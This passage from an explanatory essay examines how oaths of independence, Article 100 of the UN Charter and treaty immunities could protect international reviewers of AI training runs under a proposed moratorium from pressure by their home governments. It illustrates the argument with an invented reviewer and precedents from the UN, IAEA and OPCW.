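# Protecting international AI reviewers from pressure by their own governments: oaths, immunities and their record

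## Who would review AI training runs under a moratorium, and how could a home government pressure them?

International officials work for and answer to organisations such as the United Nations (UN) or the International Atomic Energy Agency. But their home government, meaning the government of the state whose nationality they hold, may badly want a particular decision from them. Since 1945 states have built up several protections against such pressure. Article 100 of the UN Charter sets out a duty of independence, officials promise to take no instructions from any government, treaties give them certain immunities from arrest and trial, and staff rules protect those who report interference.

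Proposals for an international moratorium on large AI training runs would create a new kind of official who needs such protections. A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A moratorium forbids runs above a certain size, but if it allows exemptions, an international body can permit particular runs, such as one for a medical model. A reviewer is the official who reads an application for an exemption and decides whether to grant it.

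### The example agreement

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a full draft of such a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop everyone, including its own members, from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until the risks are under control.

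Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones need none. Further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in around a week and 10^24 in about two years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with that much compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, but left the enforcing agency to later negotiations.

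To get approval for a training run in the middle band, the state where it will take place reports it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert arm, and supplies the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine this material under supervision, at the training site if necessary, and may refuse the run if the state gives them too little access. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and each must consent in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. These two inspectors openly represent their governments, so nobody would expect them to be independent. Once training has begun, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

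The technical body may grant exemptions from the outright ban, which Scher and colleagues call carveouts, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General judges safe. Exempted activities may exceed 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council sits above the technical body, and its first members, the United States and China, can each veto any decision the technical body makes.

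Another version of the draft spreads this power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council to grant an exemption. If all members vote, ten states can grant an exemption and six can block one, so no single state has a veto.

No such body exists. No government has adopted either text, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement was missing. The closest existing body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers only non-military AI and can advise but not forbid anything. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its forty members serve for three years in their personal capacity and write an annual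 report that must not be prescriptive. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest.

Governments disagreed over how independent even this modest panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose say in its administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 account by a former negotiator for the developing countries. The resulting resolution left open how the panel would settle its own working rules. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States opposed, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat told the Assembly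 that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. American opposition matters more than the vote total suggests, because the MIRI agreement cannot work without the United States.

The United States and China have made some progress in direct talks. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement lets foreign reviewers examine either country's training runs.

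### Three ways to staff a review

A future body could hire its reviewers as employees, which would make them international civil servants, paid by the organisation and owing a duty to it alone. They would take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal, a court inside the international system, because national courts cannot hear such cases.

It could also use experts on mission, the UN's name for people who carry out a task for it without joining its staff. Such a reviewer might be a professor who judges applications for a few weeks a year. The professor's legal protections differ from an employee's. UN rules shield experts, but not most employees, from any arrest during the mission, but they give experts no tax exemption. The professor also keeps drawing a salary from a university, very likely one in the home state.

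The international organisation could instead borrow officials from governments. An official on secondment works in the organisation but remains a government's employee and expects to go back. Parts of the MIRI agreement seem to favour this approach. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the text, representatives of each signatory staff the division that decides which AI research to restrict.

Hiring reviewers as employees seems the best way to make them independent, but few people are qualified. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and a reviewer needs much the same knowledge. Many of them would not give up a career for a post in an international secretariat, so a body in a hurry would be tempted to borrow them from their employers. Four of the forty experts on the UN panel already have their main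 job at a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations account.

The staffing choice also affects a reviewer's legal protection, which comes in two kinds. Functional immunity protects people from legal process over what they say and do in their official work, and it continues after they leave the job. Personal immunity protects them from arrest and prosecution for any act, including private ones, but only while they hold office. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, usually called the General Convention, sets out who at the UN gets each kind.

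### An invented reviewer

Suppose a moratorium is in force and a board of seven decides on exemptions by simple majority. One member is Joan Weller, a citizen of a leading AI state who used to run large training jobs at a national laboratory. Her government nominated her, and the international body employs her for three years, with a possible second term. She has kept her security clearance from her government because some applications contain classified material. Her husband teaches at a state university in her home country, and her parents live in its capital.

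Suppose a reviewer has two applications to consider. A company from her own country wants to train a drug-discovery model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ceiling, and a company from the rival state wants to do much the same. Her six colleagues are split three to three on each application.

### The levers, from mild to severe

Weller's government can begin by telling her what it wants. A ministry official calls, explains how much the drug model matters to the country and says that everyone is counting on her. The official makes no threat, but this is still an instruction, and Weller will hear it knowing what else the ministry could do.

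A government can also use money and career prospects to pressure a reviewer. It can always do this to a reviewer on secondment, because the ministry that wants the exemption also decides on her next promotion. A part-time expert may depend on a state university or a public research grant. An employee like Weller is less exposed, although a government can still offer her a well-paid post for when she leaves, or hint that she will not get one.

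When a reviewer's three-year term ends, her government can decline to nominate her again without giving a reason, and an outsider could hardly tell whether it was punishing her or making a routine change. The Director-General under the MIRI agreement is vulnerable in the same way. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years, renewable once. It seems that either the United States or China could therefore block a second term by withholding agreement, while removing a Director-General mid-term would take both. The council's members also pay for the regular budget. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a much smaller independent body on AI, judges independence by who can remove a member and who pays them. The MIRI Director-General depends on the Executive Council for both, and so on the two governments with the most at stake.

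A government can also withdraw a reviewer's passport or security clearance. Weller may be unable to reach a training site abroad without a passport. If she loses her clearance, she cannot open the classified part of a file, and her colleagues have to decide without her. Both documents belong to the state that issues them, and a security service can withdraw a clearance with almost no explanation.

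A home government could go further and prosecute a reviewer. Reviewers read other people's training code, trade secrets and sometimes state secrets, so if any of this material leaks, or a prosecutor alleges that it has, a charge of espionage or unlawful disclosure is easy to draw up. Functional immunity covers official acts, so the dispute would be over whether the alleged disclosure was an official act.

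Governments and armed movements arrest international staff, often citizens of the country where they work. In June 2026 the UN counted 73 of its personnel in detention by the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, and one staff member who had died there. The UN insisted that Yemeni nationals too are immune from legal process for their official acts, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026) reported. Mohammad El Shami, a Yemeni employee of the UN Human Rights Office whom the Houthis had seized in June 2024, also died in their custody. His family received no explanation, according to The National's *UN outrage as staff member dies in Houthi custody* (2026). In August 2026 Afghanistan's rulers detained two Afghan members of the UN political mission, as ABC News' *Afghanistan's Taliban rulers detain two members of the UN political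 mission* (2026) reported. These cases differ greatly from that of a leading AI state trying to secure one vote on a technical board, and the Houthis are not Yemen's recognised government. But they show that people with valid immunity can still be detained for two years.

Finally, a home government can pressure a reviewer through her family. Weller can live abroad and refuse to travel home, but her parents cannot easily do the same. A tax inspection or a police visit would be enough to warn her, and so would a private conversation with the university that employs her husband.

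These forms of pressure are ordered by severity, and the more severe ones may well be less likely. A phone call is easy to make and leaves no trace, whereas arresting a sitting reviewer would make news worldwide and put the moratorium at risk. Even a reviewer who never expects to be arrested may think about her next job every day.

### Approving, refusing and plain bias

If Weller's government wants its own training run approved, it needs her to overlook faults in the application. It also needs a majority, so her vote matters most when the rest of the board is evenly split. Under the MIRI agreement, a veto can block a decision but can't grant an exemption, so a state that wants one must first persuade the experts and then hope that the other power doesn't veto their decision.

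Pressure to refuse a rival's run is easier to disguise, because the reviewer can ask for more documents or complain about the quality of access, as careful reviewers do anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and with a gap of that size even a delay is worth having. The United States and China could openly veto each other's runs, but a refusal that appears to come from neutral experts would do less political damage. States without a veto could block a run only by pressuring the reviewers.

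Procedural details can determine which kind of pressure works. In the fifteen-member version of the draft, an application for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP counts as approved if the agency has not responded within thirty days, but the agency may extend its review as often as it likes. A government can therefore seek approval by pressing its reviewer to do nothing, or obstruct a run by pressing the reviewer to keep asking for more time.

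A government that pressures a reviewer may also sincerely believe that it is right. Finke discusses an expert council that would decide when to relax a cap on training. He expects states to disagree with such experts in good faith, because they weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently or are more or less cautious. He thinks they would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty. Open argument about these differences is legitimate, and a government may put its case to the board as forcefully as it likes, but trying to sway the reviewer by other means is pressure.

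National bias is a separate problem from government pressure. Weller may favour the home application without any prompting, because she knows the laboratory, trained some of its engineers and helped to write the conventions its paperwork follows. The rival's file looks unfamiliar to her and therefore riskier. An immunity does not help, since there is no threat to shield her from, and an oath helps only as far as she can notice her own leanings. A biased vote and a coerced one look the same from outside, so it is hard to tell from voting records alone whether the protections work.

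The table pairs each lever with the main protection against it. Some protections exist only in certain organisations or for certain ranks. A reviewer would also need a safe channel for reporting pressure of any kind, and the MIRI agreement includes one for whistleblowers.

| Lever | Protection meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The oath of independence, and the matching duty of governments under Article 100 not to seek to influence staff |
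| Pay and promotion | A salary from the organisation, and a ban on accepting payments or favours from governments |
| Refusal to renominate | Long or non-renewable terms; for employees, a complaint to an administrative tribunal |
| Withdrawal of passport or clearance | A travel document from the organisation, and its own vetting in place of a national clearance |
| Prosecution | Functional immunity, unless the organisation waives it |
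| Arrest | Personal immunity for those who have it; for experts on mission, immunity from arrest during the mission; for others, functional immunity if the arrest concerns official acts |
| Harm to family | Immunities for the spouses and minor children of the most senior officials; for other relatives, little beyond help with moving abroad |

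## What do Article 100 and the oath of independence require?

When a ministry official telephones Joan Weller about the drug-discovery model, the rule most likely to protect her is the one in Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, which governments wrote in 1945 and have since copied into other treaties. The first of the article's two paragraphs binds officials, and the second binds governments.

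Under the first paragraph of Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" about their duties from any government, including their own, or any other outside authority. An official who asks her foreign ministry how it would like her to decide breaks the rule even if the ministry declines to answer. Staff must also avoid any action that "might reflect on their position as international officials", which includes conduct that merely looks improper. A reviewer who dines with her country's trade minister in the week of a decision could break this rule even if she receives no instruction.

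In the second paragraph of Article 100, each member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of the officials' responsibilities and not to seek to influence them in their work. This promise is broader than the officials' own duty to refuse instructions, because it rules out any attempt to influence them, even one that fails. A government breaks it by hinting at a future job as well as by giving an order.

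Nobody reads the second paragraph of Article 100 literally, as a ban on governments arguing their case at all. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961), Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, told an Oxford audience that he often consulted national delegations in confidence and thought it helped him judge what the membership wanted. Somebody therefore has to decide where consultation ends and pressure begins, and Article 100 contains no test for this.

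Article 100 also contains no penalty. This matters mainly for governments, because the UN can discipline its own officials. The General Assembly can expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. The Assembly has never expelled a member state. According to a UN legal commentary on the later 1980s, the Secretary-General reported that governments were respecting officials' immunities less, and that some were not only arresting officials but also interfering in their contracts. The Assembly responded by calling on the Secretary-General, year after year, to take the matter up personally, although the Secretary-General has no power to punish a state.

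The wording of Article 100 also leaves gaps that would matter for AI reviewers. Governments promise not to influence "the Secretary-General and the staff", which does not include experts on mission. A professor serving part-time as an expert on mission would owe the UN independence, but the article's wording would not commit the professor's home government to respect it. A coalition outside the UN could not rely on the article at all and would have to write its own rule.

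### From the League of Nations to the Charter

The ban on instructions began with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, although the League's founding treaty had no provision on it. The first plan for the League's staff came from Maurice Hankey, the British official whom the Allied powers had offered the post of Secretary-General. He proposed nine national secretaries, each with staff from his own country, who would take turns serving the League's Council. International offices before the First World War had worked in much the same way, with officials on loan from their governments.

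Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, built a single international staff instead. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, wrote in a report that once the staff took up their posts, they were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens". The League's staff regulations then barred officials from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, in almost the same words the Charter now uses.

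The League showed that such a staff could work, but the conduct of German and Italian Fascists also showed how national pressure could weaken an official's international loyalty. According to Hammarskjöld, that experience persuaded the drafters of 1945 to include in the Charter an explicit duty for governments as well as one for officials. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the San Francisco conference and proposed the ban on instructions, which the conference accepted unanimously.

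So the United States and China, then under its Nationalist government, have agreed to this rule before. But within eight years of signing, American investigators were screening the loyalty of Americans on the UN's staff.

The founders also rejected several ideas that would have given governments influence over the secretariat. In London, the commission preparing the UN's first sessions considered a proposal to require a government's consent before the UN could hire any of that government's nationals. Its sponsor argued that governments would trust staff they had approved, and that the staff would be fully international from then on. A large majority rejected the proposal because it would let governments put indirect pressure on the Secretary-General. At San Francisco, delegates rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General as too short for an independent official. Both concerns would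 apply to Weller, whose own government nominated her for three years.

### The promise that officials make

Article 100 applies to UN staff automatically. Each of them also signs a personal promise on appointment, according to the United Nations' *Duties, Obligations and Privileges*. UN Today's *The Meaning of Ethics at the UN* reproduces the text. Officials promise to do their work "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and to consider only the interests of the United Nations. They also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source outside the organisation, and to respect the staff rules.

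The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require experts on mission to make nearly the same promise in writing, before the Secretary-General or a representative. The professor therefore has much the same duty as a full-time employee, even though Article 100 does not mention experts.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, adopted the formula with small changes. The IAEA's *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) allows staff to swear, undertake, affirm or promise. The Director General must speak the words at a public meeting of the member states, while other staff may speak them before the Director General or put them in writing. The agency's founding statute contains both the ban on instructions and a duty on member states not to influence the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention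 does the same for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff inspect chemical plants and stockpiles, and expressly names the inspectors alongside the Director-General and the other staff. Naming inspectors is a sensible precedent for AI, since governments have most reason to approach inspectors and reviewers.

The Charter bars officials from *receiving* instructions, whereas the UN declaration and the IAEA oath bar them from *accepting* any. Weller cannot stop the ministry from phoning her with an instruction, and strictly speaking she has received it once she hears it. She can still refuse to accept it, so an honest official can always keep the oath.

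The other difference concerns companies. UN staff renounce instructions from any outside "source", but IAEA staff renounce them from any outside "authority". The Director General's current oath, reproduced in the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, still uses "authority". The company that wants to train the drug model is a source of instructions, but hardly an authority. The UN's word is better for AI reviewers because a government could easily send its instructions through a company.

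### What an oath can and cannot do

An oath gives the employer clear grounds for discipline. Under the UN's 2002 regulations, if an expert on mission breaks the promise, the Secretary-General or the appointing body can reprimand the expert or end the assignment. The IAEA's Director General may dismiss permanent staff whose conduct falls short of the agency's standards of integrity. These sanctions have little effect once the job ends. The official commentary on the UN regulations acknowledges that the duty of secrecy may be hard to enforce against a former expert who leaks confidential information, and suggests at least putting a note on the person's file to prevent rehiring. Such a note would do little to deter a reviewer who has already accepted a well-paid post at home.

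The UN can also discipline staff for conduct well short of obeying a government's orders. In a case from the 1980s, a UN staff member gave colleagues an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without disclosing its source or getting his superiors' permission. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for becoming a channel for unauthorised communication between a delegation and the secretariat. The staff member challenged the censure before the UN's administrative tribunal, so the case shows how strictly a Secretary-General applied the rule, but not whether he was right to do so.

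The oath also helps the official by making a refusal less personal. Without it, Weller would have to tell the ministry that she does not want to help, which sounds disloyal. She can instead answer that she has promised not to, that she could lose her post, and that her own government has promised not to ask. This only helps against a government that minds being reminded of its promises, but many do, and a junior ministry official making an awkward call may be glad of an excuse to end it.

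Because an oath's words are public, other people can also judge an official's conduct against them. If a newspaper prints a ministry's letter to a reviewer, readers can see that something is wrong without knowing staff law. The IAEA's public ceremony for its Director General has the same effect. But someone still has to discover the pressure, and if it came in a private phone call, the official who took the call may be the only witness.

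An oath cannot release an official from duties under national law. It is a promise to an organisation, and a state that is not party to it can still enforce its laws against its own citizen. The organisations acknowledge this in their own rules. UN experts on mission must obey local law and court orders, and under the IAEA's staff regulations, immunities do not excuse anyone from observing the law.

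Suppose Weller's security clearance requires her to report regular contact with foreigners. Her colleagues on the board are foreigners, and one comes from the rival state. If her security service asks what that colleague thinks of the rival's application, her oath requires silence, while the terms of her clearance may require an answer. The oath sets out what her employer expects, but it will not help her much in a court at home.

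The delegates at San Francisco foresaw that an official's duties might conflict with her own country's position, so the Charter also provides for immunities covering official acts. In 1986 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, told the Assembly's budget committee that staff would stay independent so long as they knew they were protected from interference, prosecution, imprisonment and death.

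### The Standards of Conduct

The oath is only a few lines long and cannot cover every awkward situation, so the UN system also has a longer code, the Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), the UN body that regulates conditions of employment across the system, rewrote the code in 2025. The General Assembly approved the new version with effect from 1 January 2026, as Garwe (2026), in *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System*, told the staff associations she leads.

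The revision made the paragraph on independence firmer. The old text, in the ICSC's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023), stated that officials "should not seek nor should they accept instructions". The new text, in the International Training Centre of the ILO's *Human Resources questions* (2025), replaces "should" with "shall" and "accept" with the Charter's stricter "receive". It adds that officials must consider how others may perceive their conduct, and that officials on secondment do not represent their governments any more than other staff do.

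The Standards require officials who run projects in a particular country to consult their supervisors if they think instructions from its government threaten their independence. This rule is about host governments, but the same step suits a call from a home ministry equally well. Telling a supervisor creates a record and means the official no longer has to deal with the government alone. It works badly if the supervisor comes from the same country or would prefer not to annoy a large contributor to the budget.

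Independence also limits what officials may say. They keep their political opinions and national outlook, but may not take sides in public on controversial questions, and the 2026 text extends this to social media. Officials who disagree with their organisation's position may dissent through designated internal channels. After the UN advised its staff to keep out of the campaign to choose the next Secretary-General, Palitha Kohona, a former Sri Lankan ambassador to the UN, asked in May 2026 whether they should "remain mute" even when states violate the Charter, according to IPS's *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026).

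Publicity might be Weller's best defence against her ministry, but a public complaint could break the rules on discretion that come with her oath. If the internal channel fails, she has to choose between keeping quiet and risking discipline.

### Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and the neutral official

All these texts rest on the belief that people can put their national loyalties aside at work. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected that belief, telling the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann took this to mean that the Soviet government now thought an impartial civil servant impossible in so divided a world. The remark comes from Hammarskjöld's account of Lippmann's article, and Hammarskjöld left open whether it was a fair summary of Soviet policy.

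Khrushchev was in a dispute with Hammarskjöld over the Congo, where UN troops were deployed and the central government had split into rival camps with different foreign backers. The Soviet Union accused Hammarskjöld of bias in how he ran the operation. In 1960 Khrushchev had proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, communist and non-aligned states.

The argument that officials cannot be neutral still deserves an answer on its merits. People's backgrounds shape their values, and those values can affect their decisions in any post that requires judgement. If so, calling officials neutral only hides whose values those are, and it would be more honest to appoint open representatives of each side and let them watch one another. The MIRI agreement already does this at training sites, where an American and a Chinese inspector must both consent.

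Hammarskjöld replied at Oxford on 30 May 1961 by distinguishing two meanings of neutrality. The first is never taking a stand on a political question. The League's secretariat had more or less managed that, but the Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give the Secretary-General political tasks, and he could not drop them merely because some states disliked the result. The second is working without letting national interests or ideology influence the work, which he said was as binding as ever. Officials could still have sympathies and ideals. As he told the press two weeks later, "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action". Officials had to know their own reactions and check that these did not affect what they did, as judges must.

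The two men agreed, then, that everyone has opinions. Khrushchev's conclusion also assumes that people cannot act against their sympathies, and his remark includes no evidence for this. Judges sometimes rule against the side they would like to win. We would need studies of how international officials vote, rather than a lecture, to know how often they do the same.

Hammarskjöld's reply also has a weak point. Under his final test, officials have done their duty if they know themselves to be free of personal influence. An official with a bias she has never noticed passes that test as easily as an impartial one. He added that if respect for law and truth brings officials into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of their neutrality. But partisan officials will also come into conflict with some interest, and will explain it the same way.

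His practical advice is more convincing. Officials can rely less on personal judgement by looking for guidance in the Charter, in the decisions of the UN's main bodies and in general principles of law. They should report fully to those bodies and ask for instructions where they can get them. For the Congo he also used an advisory committee of governments with opposing views. The Security Council's resolution was still hard to apply neutrally because, by his own account, it gave him little guidance once the Congolese government had split.

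Weller can check the arithmetic on whether a planned run stays below 10^24 FLOP and reach the same answer as a reviewer from a rival country. But the MIRI draft leaves the question of whether a drug-discovery model is safe to the Director-General's judgement, and there her position is much closer to Hammarskjöld's in the Congo. Detailed criteria for exemptions would probably protect her impartiality better than a stricter oath.

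Khrushchev's remedy, however, looks better for a moratorium than it did for peacekeeping. Three secretaries-general with a veto each might have paralysed the Congo operation in the middle of a war. If two national inspectors cannot agree on a training run, the ban stays in force and a useful model goes untrained. The greater danger is that the two governments agree too readily and each approves the other's risky run. Inspectors who openly represent their governments can make that trade without breaking any promise, while those under an oath of independence would have to break it.

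### How independence is written for AI experts now

Two official panels of AI experts have their own independence rules. Neither can permit or forbid a training run, so neither has faced the kind of pressure Weller would. But their rules show what governments have recently been willing to put in writing.

The current members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. They sit in their personal capacity, so a member from Russia or the United States does not speak for that state. They must keep their declarations of interest up to date throughout the term, and the UN General Assembly required candidates to commit to "scientific independence and integrity". Some members nonetheless come from governments or international organisations, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and it is harder to believe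 that members act in a personal capacity when a government pays their salary. The United States opposed the panel partly because it feared that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, as the Inquirer reported.

The second panel advises the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the EU's AI Act, and can formally alert it to dangerous models by a simple majority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to sixty members, with at least one from each EU or associated country that puts forward a qualified applicant and no more than three from any one country. The AI Act forbids these experts to seek or take instructions from anyone. The first half of Article 100 contains the same rule in slightly different words.

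The EU's rules on ties to companies are much stricter than the UN's. The European Commission's call for candidates (2025) bars experts from having a job at, or a contract with, a provider of AI systems at any time during their term. The UN panel has no such bar, which is how employees of technology companies could join it. EU experts must also publish their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members. But the EU panel is less independent of its own secretariat. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel can adopt rules of procedure only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. The AI Office, which the panel advises, helps to run that secretariat.

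The UN panel's arrangements drew criticism as soon as its first report appeared. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had no way to check how the panel secured its independence from companies or states. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. It included no declarations of individual members' interests, and it did not explain how the members had settled their disagreements or why they had put catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harms. The critics stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

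They proposed that the panel publish its method, deliberations, disagreements and every member's interests, and that a standing committee handle conflicts. They also wanted pooled funding, so that no government's money would be tied to a particular piece of work, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

The United Nations' *FAQ*, from shortly before the report came out, partly answers these criticisms by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. That is an advantage over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But the critics have a point about the secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates. Member states had been unwilling to give that office the job during the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign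 Relations. The complaint about missing declarations is also strong, since members already have to disclose their interests to the UN, and publishing those disclosures would take little extra work.

The proposal to keep records of what each member said would be risky for a body that makes decisions. Such records help outsiders spot bias, but they also let a home government check whether its reviewer did as it asked. This would be less of a problem for an advisory panel than for Weller's board.

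None of the five proposals is an oath, and it is unclear whether the UN panel's members have taken one. The resolution that created the panel provides for neither an oath nor immunities. But people who are assigned a task by a UN body can be experts on mission without signing a contract, as members of the UN's International Law Commission are. The General Assembly appointed all forty panel members, so they may have this status. If they do, they should have signed the UN's written declaration, and they hold an expert's immunities under the General Convention. Instead of an oath, the EU's experts sign a commitment to act in the public interest. The EU's immunities cover its officials and other servants, a group that probably excludes outside experts.

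Both panels' rules mainly cover interests that a member already has, such as a job, a contract or a shareholding. A declaration of interests can show that a reviewer used to work for a national laboratory, but not that her ministry will later call to pressure her. Neither panel's founding rules include a promise by governments not to apply such pressure.

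## What do privileges and immunities cover?

Joan Weller's oath binds her, and a rule like Article 100 would bind her government, but neither stops a company from suing her or a prosecutor from charging her. To prevent this, states grant international officials immunities. They also grant privileges, which exempt officials from ordinary obligations such as income tax.

The Charter entitles UN officials to the privileges and immunities they need for independent work, but it does not list them. The General Convention does, and its text is in the UN General Assembly's *Privileges And Immunities of The United Nations* (1946). 137 states had joined the convention by 1998. An AI body outside the UN would need its own treaty, and the drafters would very likely start from this one.

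### Officials, senior officials and experts

Section 18 of the General Convention gives ordinary officials functional immunity, which covers only their official words and acts. If Weller had this immunity and refused the drug-discovery run, the company could not sue her for its lost profits, but a cyclist she knocked down on her day off could still sue her. Section 18 does not mention arrest, so an ordinary official arrested over official work has to argue, as the UN does, that the arrest is a form of legal process.

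Section 18 also exempts officials from national tax on their UN salaries and from national service, and exempts them and their dependants from immigration restrictions. The exemption from national service matters because a government that can call up a reviewer for the army can remove her from the board. Some states have not accepted all of these exemptions. When a committee of the UN General Assembly approved the draft in 1946, the American delegate entered reservations on tax and national service for American nationals, and the United States kept both exceptions when it joined in 1970.

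Section 19 adds personal immunity and a diplomat's other protections for the Secretary-General, the Assistant Secretaries-General, and their spouses and minor children. The head of an AI body would presumably belong in this group. The drafters would have to choose whether to include seven board members too, which is an important choice for Weller.

Section 22 gives experts on mission functional immunity and protects them from arrest during the mission. No authority may seize their baggage or read their papers. They may also write to the UN in code and receive its letters by courier or in sealed bags. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), an opinion about the Romanian rapporteur Dumitru Mazilu, confirmed that experts have these protections even when they do not travel, including in their own country (Grabowska-Biernat, 2024,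 *Privileges and immunities of experts in special procedures*).

| | Ordinary officials (Section 18) | Most senior officials (Section 19) | Experts on mission (Section 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official words and acts | Immune, including after leaving | Immune, including after leaving | Immune, including after the mission |
| Arrest | No separate protection; the UN treats arrest over official acts as barred | Immune while in office | Immune during the mission, including its journeys |
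| Private acts | No immunity | Immune while in office, with a few exceptions in civil cases | Open to lawsuits, but no arrest during the mission |
| Papers | Only documents that belong to the UN or that it holds | The same, and private papers as well | All papers and documents |
| Communications | The UN's own codes and couriers | The same, with a diplomat's protection for letters | Codes, couriers and sealed bags for contact with the UN |
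| Travel | A UN travel document; no immigration restrictions | The same, with a diplomat's treatment | A UN certificate that the journey is official |
| Family | No immigration restrictions for spouse and dependent relatives; help with leaving in a crisis | Diplomatic immunities for spouse and minor children | Nothing |

### Inspectors at sensitive sites

The state that controls a training site could detain a visiting reviewer, search her laptop or accuse her of spying, which are risks that a reviewer at a desk does not face. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced these risks for decades, and the treaties they work under are the closest model for AI.

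The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the Agency* (1959) supplies the missing protection from arrest. When the agency's ordinary staff carry out an inspection, or travel to or from one, they temporarily receive an expert's immunities on top of their own, according to the English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). The first expert immunity listed there is immunity from arrest and detention. Many states have to write such promises into national law before their judges will apply them. Britain did so for the agency's experts in an order that expressly includes inspectors under *Part V Experts*.

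Chemical inspectors have stronger protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, members of an OPCW inspection team have the same immunity from arrest and prosecution as diplomats, and nobody can compel them to give evidence as witnesses. Their living quarters, papers, records and the samples they carry are inviolable, meaning the state may not enter, search or seize them, although it may check the team's equipment on arrival. At an AI site, the equivalent of a chemical sample would be a training log or a copy of a partly trained model. It would need the same protection, because otherwise the state could seize the drive holding it at the airport without having to threaten the inspector.

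In return, a state may refuse any proposed inspector within thirty days without giving a reason. It may also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team for that visit. Otherwise, it could choose its own inspectors by objecting after seeing the names for a particular inspection.

These immunities apply mainly in the country under inspection. They last from the team's arrival until its departure, though immunity for official acts continues afterwards. Inspectors also have some protection while travelling through other states. An inspector who flies home for a holiday has only the general immunities of OPCW staff. A treaty that copied the chemical weapons rules for AI reviewers would therefore protect Weller well at a data centre in the rival state, but much less well when she visited her parents in her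 own country.

*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015), a study of the OPCW's legal position, found almost no legal conflicts over its immunities, even though inspection teams and confidential information raised difficulties for member states. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how rarely states have wanted to arrest OPCW inspectors.

### Who owns the immunity, and who can lift it

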